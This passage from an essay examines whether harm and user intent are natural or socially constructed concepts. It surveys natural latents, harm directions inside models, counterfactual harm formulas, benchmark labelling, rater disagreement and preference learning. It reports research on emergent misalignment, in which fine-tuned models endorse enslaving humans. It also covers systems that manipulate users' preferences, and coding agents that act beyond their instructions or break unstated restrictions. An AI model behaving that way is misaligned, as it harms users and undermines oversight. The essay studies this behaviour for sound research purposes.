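P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

**Redundancy** means that either part alone is enough to work out the summary:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once we know the temperature, we can learn nothing more about the molecules on the right from those on the left.

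Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two regions but think in different concepts. Bob's summary, whatever it is, also explains everything that connects the regions. Alice can read the temperature off either region, so the two regions share this information. Bob's summary must contain all the information they share, so Alice's concept can be computed from his. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents carry this guarantee. Bob could use a full description of either the left region or the right region as his summary, and Alice's concept can be computed from each only if it meets the redundancy condition.

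The theorem allows for some error, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits.

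However, the guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and for many pairs of parts no natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell do not try to show that harm or intent is a natural latent. A broken leg looks like a plausible case, because a doctor can detect it from an X-ray or from the way the patient walks. An insult looks like a poor one, because the same words can hurt a stranger and amuse a friend, so nobody can infer the harm from the words alone.

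### Whether AI models converge

Wentworth and Lorell also appeal to evidence that different AI models represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from pictures.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Larger models represent each item with more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated models. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models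 have 2,304, so the highest score tends to be higher for larger models by chance alone.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that, for example, a picture of a dog went with the caption for a bridge, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. The convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. If two unrelated models each list the 10 nearest neighbours of every item in a set of 1,000, they should share about 1% of them (10/999) by chance. Real models shared significantly more than chance.

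*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models with random settings, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates the type of measure it used, so the exact figures may mean little, but some of the similarity probably comes from the models' common design and not from the world.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it reports no consensus on what the models converge to. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies disagree because they use different criteria of similarity. Results on convergence itself therefore differ between reasonable ways of measuring it.

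Agreement about which items are similar is also weaker than agreement about how to categorise them. Two models might both place a threat closer to an insult than to a recipe but set different boundaries for "harmful". Critics of racial categories mostly object to where people draw the boundaries, and they can accept that some people resemble each other more than others do.

### Harm inside language models

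Some researchers have looked for harm inside language models. A model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 study, compared these lists at the end of the user's request and at the last symbol before the model's reply. At the end of the request, the lists clustered by whether the request was harmful, even if the model then gave the wrong response. Just before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

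The researchers then subtracted the average list for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction". They also extracted a refusal direction, then added each direction to the model's representation of a harmless request and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

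Later work found a similar separation in other models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model that detected harm in much the same way in English and several Indian languages. The similarity between the model's harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal never exceeded 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

These results support the view that a model's representation of harm is more than a list of things its developer told it to refuse. But the harmfulness direction depends on the researchers' labels, because they found it by first sorting requests into harmful and harmless. If they had counted insults as harmless, they would have computed a somewhat different direction. A model can also apply the same standard in many languages even when speakers of those languages disagree about what is harmful.

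The harm direction also varied across risk categories, while the refusal direction was more consistent. "Harm" may therefore be a family of related concepts inside the model, to which training attached a more uniform response.

Models may also differ from each other. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the harm direction with directions for the moral foundations, a list of basic moral concerns from psychology. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS and some other reasoning models, about 85% of the harm direction lay outside the moral foundation directions, but the overlap was larger in OLMo-3. This is some evidence against the idea that all models converge on the same concept of harm.

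### Bad behaviour that spreads

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave violent advice. About 20% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, compared with none before the training. The rate reached about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

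In a control experiment, the model learned from the same insecure code, but the users in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The bad behaviour did not spread in the same way. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. If so, the model has some representation of intent that no annotator supplied, although it is of the assistant's intent, not the user's.

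*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* helps explain why bad behavior learned in one area spreads to others. Models can learn to behave badly in one area only, but behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution. We would expect this if models already had a broad concept of badness that training could activate.

However, the concept might be closer to social disapproval than to harm. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. Such tastes hurt nobody, yet 15.9% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. Training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect. One reader of Woodruff's post proposed looking at questions where the popular answer is bad advice, to see whether the model had learned to be harmful or just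 to be disliked.

Betley and colleagues also produced the effect with number sequences from a model they had told to be evil. These often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that misalignment could pass through number sequences even after researchers removed such numbers, so the associations may not have caused the effect. The experiment on tastes is therefore better evidence about disapproval than the one on numbers.

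How much bad behaviour spreads also depends on how researchers measure it. Most studies report a single rate based on a few questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The single rate tracked the average change well, with a correlation of 0.84, but often missed which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The two methods also ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders.

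This resembles the findings about race, where changing the categories usually left a wide gap but altered its details. The models also differed widely, with average changes ranging from 0.001 to 0.565. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method barely affected the most resistant model, so that result may be weak evidence about its concepts. They note that the cause of the spread is still contested.

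### Race would pass the same test

If every model did learn the same concept of harm without labels, we might infer that harm does not depend on social practice. Race, which Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss, is a good test of this inference because it is also easy to learn, even from data that leaves it out.

BISG, which estimates race from surnames and addresses, comes close to treating race as a natural latent. It assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group, which is the mediation condition. It works best when each one predicts race well, which is roughly the redundancy condition.

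In a hypothetical city with two racial groups of equal size, an auditor who knows nothing about a resident has one bit of uncertainty about the person's race. If 95% of each group has surnames typical of that group and lives in that group's half of the city, either a surname or an address reduces the uncertainty to 0.29 bits. Race is a rough natural latent in this city. If the city then ends its segregation and both groups spread out evenly, an address leaves the full bit of uncertainty, and race no longer meets the redundancy condition for surname and address.

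Nobody's ancestry or surname changed. Race had been easy to infer from addresses because landlords, banks and officials had restricted where people could live. This is true on both the thin and thick views of race, since even a trait that exists before any discrimination came to correlate with addresses only through segregation.

Learners converge on whatever helps them predict, and much of what they predict is human behaviour. *A path to AI* (2017) observes that a simulator of the world would make poor predictions if it left out social constructs such as money and borders. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) concludes that if neural networks develop the same concepts as we do, this would suggest that humans also form concepts to solve prediction problems, rather than having an innate ability to find the kinds that exist in nature.

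A defender of natural abstractions can accept all this. The theorem takes the patterns in the world as given, whether physics or a housing policy produced them. Money is constructed, but an AI that shares our concept of it can still follow instructions about it. If an AI can learn our concepts of harm and intent in the same way, different ways of measuring them should agree more often, which is an advantage over a vague label.

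Agreement between models does not settle who is entitled to assign the labels, or whether using them changes behaviour. Models trained on American records from the 1930s would probably all learn the rule that a single African ancestor made a person Black. Their agreement would show that officials had applied the rule consistently, but would not be a reason to accept it.

Harm and intent also differ from race in how they depend on social practice, which learnability does not reveal. A poison would damage the liver even in a society with no concept of harm, so that kind of harm depends little on social practice. Theft depends on it more, because theft requires rules about who owns what. A chatbot's harm score may count both kinds. A user's intent can also involve social institutions, as when someone plans to sell a house. But the user has the plan before any annotator labels it, whereas on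 the thick view a person's race consists partly in how other people treat them.

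## Harm as a formal variable

Even saying how much harm a poison did requires comparing the victim's condition with some other condition, and people can disagree about which one to use.

To decide what an outcome should be compared with, philosophers often use the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. For example, a thief who takes $100 harms the victim, who would otherwise still have the money. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) calls this account a main contender in the debate.

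### Golf clubs and cannonballs

The account has trouble with omissions. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than if he had received the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him.

It also has trouble with preemption, in which one cause produces an effect before another cause can. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. *The preemption problem* argues that none of the attempts to solve this works.

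Even ordinary cases of harm may be less clear than they look. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarizes an argument by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh that in most standard cases, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that they would not have been. Peet and Pitcovski's *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022) raises the similar problem that if physical processes involve chance, almost anything might have happened to the victim without the harm, from very good to very bad.

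Some philosophers have concluded that the concept of harm is faulty. Ben Bradley called it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. Alastair Norcross holds, in essence, that no acts really harm, a view that *Some Acts Really Harm* disputes. Lawmakers can't drop the word as easily. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) note in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the proposal for Europe's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

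### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the comparative account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Half of the patients whom treatment 1 doesn't help survive anyway, so both treatments have an 80% survival rate.

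| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

The last two rows assume that a treatment works equally well on patients who would have died without it and on those who would have lived. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. An algorithm that maximizes survival rates the two treatments equally.

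Their formula for the harm of an action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, is

h(a, x, y) = sum over y\* of P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

U measures how well off the person is, and ā is a default action that someone has chosen for comparison. Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and y\* stands for each of its possible values. The formula adds up the losses in cases where the default would have been better, weighting each loss by its probability. If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. A designer can multiply this harm by a chosen penalty and subtract the result from the ordinary score. With a penalty of 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

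The formula uses probabilities, so it doesn't need a definite fact about what would have happened, which partly answers Wingårdh. But the probabilities have to come from a causal model. If we know only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive, the share of treated patients who died but would have lived without treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 20%.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that comparing treatments in pairs can go round in a circle. They imagine three options for tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

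- **No treatment** leads to outcome 1 for a sixth of patients and 4 for the rest.
- **Strong antibiotics** lead to 2 for half of patients and 5 for the other half.
- **Weak antibiotics** lead to 3 for five-sixths of patients and 6 for the rest.

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many people as it hurt would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if they had not been treated.

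Sawant and Stensrud would call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average welfare, which always gives a consistent ranking. If the ranks serve as the measure of welfare, all three options average 3.5. This rule seems to give up too much, because it also erases the difference between the two treatments in the first example. The circle arises because the comparison counts how many people do worse, ignores by how much, and changes the baseline at each step. Richens and colleagues' penalized score avoids the circle as long as it compares every treatment with the same default, since each treatment then gets a single number.

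Later AI research still uses a comparison action to define harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI causes relative to a baseline decision, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm for any pair of actions.

### A default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues choose a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms a person if two conditions hold:

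1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If the default is that Robin has no new golf clubs, Batman hasn't harmed him by not giving him any. But if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default could include the clubs, in which case Batman has harmed him.

They apply the same idea to a customer who leaves no tip. They think it reasonable to say that the customer harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The act and the money are the same in both places, so even a financial harm can depend on social practice, which sets the default.

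To deal with preemption, Beckers and colleagues hold some facts fixed at their actual values. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because a heart attack had already killed him. If we keep fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues get similar results by counting only some of the causal routes from an action to its outcome.

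Each team has a counterexample to the other's definition. In Beckers and colleagues' example, a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If prescribing the drug is the default action, the harm is zero under the other team's formula. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural default is no treatment. In their own counterexample, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, but a second one would have killed him if the officer had tried. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired, so it implies that the officer harmed the soldier even though he could not have saved him.

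I think the most instructive example is a pair of stories with the same causal model. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. Many people say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story but not in the second. Richens and colleagues get both answers by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve in the first story and including it in the second. They acknowledge that the person using the formula must make this choice.

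### The same answer measured against two baselines

The choice of baseline matters just as much for a chatbot. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for advice and ends up at welfare 6 on an agreed scale. The user would have been at 5 with no answer and at 8 with the answer that a competent adviser owes a client.

Harm compared with no answer = max{0, 5 − 6} = 0

Harm compared with competent advice = max{0, 8 − 6} = 2

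Beckers and colleagues' definition gives the same result, with harm if the default is 8 but not if it is 5. *What it means for an event to harm* instead defends a historical baseline, which is the person's earlier condition. If the user was at 7 before falling ill and asking for advice, the loss is 1.

The baseline can also change which of two chatbots looks safer. Suppose that, on a scale where higher is better, chatbot A always leaves users at 6, while chatbot B leaves nine in ten at 8 and one in ten at 4. Compared with no answer (5), A does no harm and B does an average of 0.1 per user. Compared with competent advice (8), A does 2 and B does only 0.4. If a company sells its chatbot as a source of medical advice, it is reasonable to use competent advice as the baseline, but that choice is a judgment about what the company owes its users.

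### How developers label harm

Companies rarely know how well off a user would have been with a different answer, so in practice they label the text. The nonprofit MLCommons publishes a widely used set of tests called AILuminate. Version 1.1, described in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, tests chatbots in English and French on 12 categories of hazard, including violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, defamation, hate, privacy and specialized advice.

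Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) set out the rules for the first full version in *AILUMINATE*. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm and say the categories were not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm. Many of the boundaries are conventions. Under these rules, a chatbot may encourage smoking but not cutting, because smokers do not smoke to hurt themselves. It may demean people for their profession, but not for sensitive personal characteristics. It may also spread damaging falsehoods about people who have been dead for at least 25 years.

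Under the rule on specialized advice, raters pass medical advice if it comes with a disclaimer and fail it otherwise, and they must ignore whether it seems true. The label can therefore be a poor measure of harm, since raters would fail an answer that left the user better off but lacked a disclaimer, and pass a dangerously wrong answer that included one.

AILuminate's raters must also apply only the written policy, not their personal views. They rate a small share of the answers, and MLCommons uses those ratings to check and improve a group of AI models that label the rest. It uses several models so that no single developer's model can favour that developer's products, and it keeps the models' identities secret so that companies can't use them to earn a perfect score. Developers train similar classifiers, often called guard models, to screen their chatbots' inputs and outputs.

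Developers also write their own policies, which can cover quite different dangers. Some frameworks for the most powerful models concentrate on large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over the AI, and do not cover insults.

### How far raters disagree

For years, most safety datasets gave each answer a single label, which hid any disagreement among raters. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection that kept every rater's judgment. *SimBench* (2025) reports that in one part of this collection, 173 raters from the United States and India judged a chatbot's last reply in 990 conversations, with about 72 responses to each question.

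Raters often disagreed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of only 0.24, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), in a DICES sample with 123 ratings per item. If half of all labels were "unsafe", two random raters would disagree 50% of the time by chance, and 38% of the time with agreement of 0.24.

Raters' age, gender and other demographic traits were weak predictors of their answers in this sample. These traits were better predictors in a larger dataset on toxic comments, where agreement was about as low (0.27) but age in particular was a strong predictor. So two datasets can show similar amounts of disagreement for different reasons.

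Other studies from 2025 found clearer differences between groups:

- **Images.** *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) repeatedly drew five ratings of each AI-generated image from one group and five from everyone else. Pools of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 images for bias that the other raters considered safe.
- **Toxic language.** *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared raters from the group that a text was about with raters from outside it. Their ratings differed by more than chance would explain (p < 0.01), with the largest differences in median ratings for texts about Asian people, Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A p-value shows that a difference is unlikely to be luck, but not that it is large.

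Companies often use panels of three to five raters, and panels this small can exaggerate such differences. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another consider an image unsafe. A majority of five raters from the first group will flag it 68% of the time, compared with 32% for the second group, so the gap nearly doubles.

Demographic groups also predict individuals' views only roughly. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research in which raters' moral values or individual rating habits predicted safety labels better than demographics did. It still finds that culture matters, even in datasets not designed to reveal cultural disagreement. An auditor who sorted raters only by race or gender would therefore miss much of the disagreement, and would need the same doubtful demographic data that fairness metrics use.

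### Injury and death

The four questions raised by race and gender have fairly reassuring answers when the harm is a death or a serious injury. If bad advice kills the user, their welfare drops to 0. The harm is 5 against one baseline and 8 against the other, so the death counts as harm under both definitions. A researcher can also treat the advice and the injury as separate variables, because the same injury could have had another cause. Labelling a broken leg does not change it, and a doctor can identify it without any special authority over the patient.

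Beckers and colleagues note that people disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain does harm, and they treat this as a disagreement about the default. Their example of a self-driving car shows that the list of options matters too. To avoid a worse crash, the car swerves into a fence and injures the driver, Bob. If its only other option was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob, but the harm was excusable. If, as Bob claims, it could have alerted him in time for him to steer clear, that excuse no longer holds.

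A chatbot's safety score also usually counts answers that might lead to injuries, rather than the injuries themselves. Raters who agree that death is bad can therefore still disagree about whether a paragraph on chemistry makes death more likely.

### Offence, stereotypes and dignity

For offence, stereotyping and loss of dignity, the answers are much closer to those for race and gender. The main difficulty is that people disagree about whether the person is worse off at all, rather than about which baseline to use. A few such disputes can affect a chatbot's grade. To earn AILuminate's top grade, a chatbot must give violating answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, so in a test of 12,000 prompts, 12 disputed jokes graded as violations would be enough to lose it.

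An insult is also hard to separate from its harm, since being treated as an inferior may itself be the loss of dignity. The formal definitions can accommodate this. Richens and colleagues let welfare depend directly on the action as well as on its outcome. Beckers and colleagues combine everything that matters to the person into one outcome and forbid changes to its parts, much as Mossé and colleagues keep race and its components out of the same diagram. But neither formula supplies a value for the lost dignity, so someone still has to assign one.

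Measuring this kind of harm could change what counts as harm, though there is little evidence for this. If safety tests led every chatbot to give careful advice, users might come to expect it, as American waiters expect tips. The default would rise from 5 to 8, and an answer that once counted as harmless would count as harmful. A more immediate risk is that developers add disclaimers to improve their scores, which would change how answers are labelled without reducing the harm.

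The hardest question is who has the standing to decide what counts as harmful. *ModelCitizens* uses "missed harm" for cases where outsiders overlook something that members of the group find harmful, and "amplified harm" for cases where outsiders object to something that members consider benign. Both terms treat the group's own members as the authority, which is reasonable for a slur, but members of a group also disagree with each other. In AILuminate, whoever wrote the policy has that authority. For its newer tests in Asia, MLCommons is adapting the 12 categories to each region instead of merely translating them, according to *Expanding AILuminate*, and its regional partners decide what counts as an appropriate answer.

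### Error, vagueness or construction

A skeptic could reply that disagreement among raters doesn't show that harm is constructed, because raters get tired and misread things. Suppose that half of a set of conversations really are unsafe, and that each rater gets a random quarter of them wrong. Chance-corrected agreement would then be 0.25, close to the DICES figure, even though every conversation had a correct label. A majority vote of five raters would get about one in ten conversations wrong, and a majority vote of 123 would get almost none wrong.

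Researchers can test this explanation. If random error were the only cause of disagreement, about three-quarters of raters would give the same answer on every conversation. Even splits on many conversations would mean that the disagreement has another cause as well.

"Harmful" might be vague in the way "bald" is, with clear cases at each end and a blurred boundary between them. No exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who is not bald, but this does not make baldness a social construction. Detailed definitions like AILuminate's should reduce this vagueness, but MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) says that judgments of what is appropriate remain subjective even when a dataset's creators have written very specific categories.

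Differences in knowledge may explain why raters from different groups give systematically different answers, a pattern that random error and simple vagueness don't easily explain. Members of a group may recognize an insult that outsiders miss, in which case the outsiders are wrong. *Just a strange pic* (2025) describes research suggesting that raters draw on personal and social experience rather than apply labels mechanically, which fits differences in knowledge as well as differences in values.

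An example from MLCommons shows that raters can be wrong about a harm even when it is socially constructed. A user asks a chatbot whether to give a clock to a Chinese colleague who is retiring. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for attending to someone at a funeral, so the gift can cause offence. A rater who sees no problem with the gift is mistaken, and more knowledge would correct the mistake. Yet the offence exists only because of a language and a custom. More raters or better training would help a company learn the custom, but would not settle what it should do when people who all know the custom still disagree about whether the gift is harmful.

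## User intent as a formal variable

The user who asked about the clock presumably wanted to please a retiring colleague. A chatbot that just recommended a handsome clock would have answered the question but spoiled the gift. AI developers often say their systems should follow the user's intent, but "intent" covers several things, which can call for different actions.

### Six readings of one request

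*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow. Suppose Maya tells an AI agent, a program that can act on her computer as well as chat, to "clean up this folder". The folder holds duplicates, old drafts, receipts and a few of a colleague's files.

| What the agent follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions (what Maya says) | Delete everything, which leaves the folder perfectly clean |
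| Expressed intentions (what she means) | Delete the duplicates and sort the rest |
| Revealed preferences (what she chooses) | Delete the old drafts too, because she usually does |
| Informed preferences (what she would want if she knew more) | Keep the receipts, because the tax office may ask for them |
| Interests (what benefits her) | Make a backup first, though she thinks backups are a waste of time |
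| Values (what the agent ought to do) | Leave the colleague's files alone, even if she wants them gone |

Gabriel raises objections to each. Following instructions literally can give people something they didn't want, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions are a better guide, but Maya may be misinformed, or may want to hurt her colleague. Her past behaviour is ambiguous, since she may have deleted old drafts because she dislikes clutter or because her last computer was full. People also choose things that harm them, and those who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. Nobody can observe what Maya would want if she knew more, and a well-informed person can still be malicious. An agent isn't entitled to steal for her even if stealing would serve her real interests. People disagree about values and about who should choose them.

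Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these, such as letting people direct the system as they like unless this would harm someone else. That principle needs a definition of harm, so the disputes about baselines apply to it too.

According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers in practice rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their choices or clicks suggest they want.

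### How a preference becomes a number

Chatbot developers commonly collect preferences by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They then train a second program, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

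Here u is an answer's score and e is about 2.718. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%. The developer sees only the choices and infers the scores from them.

The model assumes that a stable preference exists before anyone asks about it, and it treats inconsistent answers as noise. If one person compares A and B many times and picks A 73% of the time, the model scores A 1 point higher than B. It gives the same difference if 73 people out of 100 always pick A and the other 27 always pick B, so the scores don't distinguish one person's wavering from disagreement among people with firm views.

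### Pooling users who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a reward model has no data on something that affects people's choices, such as who they are. Its example is a chatbot that advises on college applications. Most of the chatbot's customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students, so it learns to mention the grant less. Most users then have slightly less to read, but a poorer student could miss the chance to go to college. The students' incomes, which would reveal the problem, are missing from the data, much as race was missing from Ally's loan files.

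Suppose that 60% of users prefer answer A by 1 unit of welfare and 40% prefer answer B by 10 units. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of about 0.4. But the average effect on welfare of choosing A over B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

so users would be better off on average with B.

This result depends on how consistent the users are. If they choose with the randomness the formula describes, people who slightly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while the others almost always pick B. A then wins only 44% of the comparisons and B comes out ahead, because the first group's inconsistent choices reflect its weak preference. The model's estimate of B's lead is still only about 0.25 instead of 3.4.

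When there are more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model ranks each answer by how often it beats the others, if the pairs are drawn at random, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose again that people always pick their favourite, but add a third answer, C. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of those against A and all of those against C, an average of 70%, so it moves into first place, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody prefers C to B. A company could therefore change what its chatbot learns by changing which other answers people see. The 60% could also put A back in first place by pretending to prefer C to B, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback may have a reason to misreport what they want.

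Pooling does not distort the ranking if the differences between users act like the same random noise on every answer. But no method can guarantee the correct ranking by average welfare from choices alone, no matter how many choices are available.

The missing information can also be the standard that people applied. In one public dataset, some people judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A model trained on both sets of judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harm judgments. They also built a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy in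 judging helpfulness. The method can detect that people disagree without information about who they are, but someone still has to decide whose view should prevail.

### Preferences that the system changes

Pooling would be harmless if all users wanted the same thing, but an AI system might also change what a user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, added this possibility to the standard model of an AI system that acts over time. The standard model scores every step with one fixed function, R. Theirs lets the function depend on θ, the user's current state of mind, and lets the system's actions alter θ. A system that tries to please the user at every moment then maximizes

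sum over steps t of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the system's action.

In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate seeing one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. The system loses 100 points on the first, regains them on the second, and is 100 points ahead after the third. If it plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him.

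Judging by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it can trap people in preferences they would otherwise outgrow. A therapy chatbot designed this way might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that a patient would eventually have questioned. Judging by the user's final preferences instead lets the system manipulate the user freely. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a flaw in each. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if no version of the user, before or after any influence, would have preferred to have no system. In Bob's case, this rules out every action.

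They also point out that the mathematics may not determine which version of Bob to serve. Suppose the system recommends exercise classes, which Bob hates until he has tried one. The numbers could be the same, but many people would now side with the later Bob. The two stories about theft and torture raised the same difficulty for harm.

These small invented examples prove that an objective can fail but do not measure how often assistants change people's minds. Carroll and colleagues cite flattery by chatbots and clickbait in recommender systems as documented behaviour that fits their model. They compare ignoring such influence to fairness through unawareness, because a system can shift preferences whether or not its designers represent them.

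### Asking the user

An agent that doesn't know what Maya means can ask her. Several studies from 2026 tested whether agents ask, and mostly found that they guess instead.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested coding agents on 69 routine software maintenance jobs, such as clearing out old build files. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, some precise and some vague, all with the same intended action. When the instruction named its target exactly, 68% of the agents' actions did what the user intended and nothing more. This fell to 9% with the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Depending on the agent, 27% to 46% of runs changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary, and agents asked the user a question in 2% to 45% of runs. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake could damage a shared system (64%) as when it could not (65.5%).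 They ran without the usual requests for permission, and most used small models, so these rates may not apply to the strongest systems or to closely supervised ones.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested newer models on 48 tasks with different parts of the instructions removed. When the restrictions on what they were allowed to do were left out, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, about the same as with full instructions. But they broke the unstated restrictions in 95% of runs, including every run in which they finished the task. It seems harsh to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned, though it could have asked. Nobody answered the questions that agents did ask, but the paper estimates that answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and only from 0 to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. These estimates suggest that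 agents are better at noticing a missing goal than missing restrictions.

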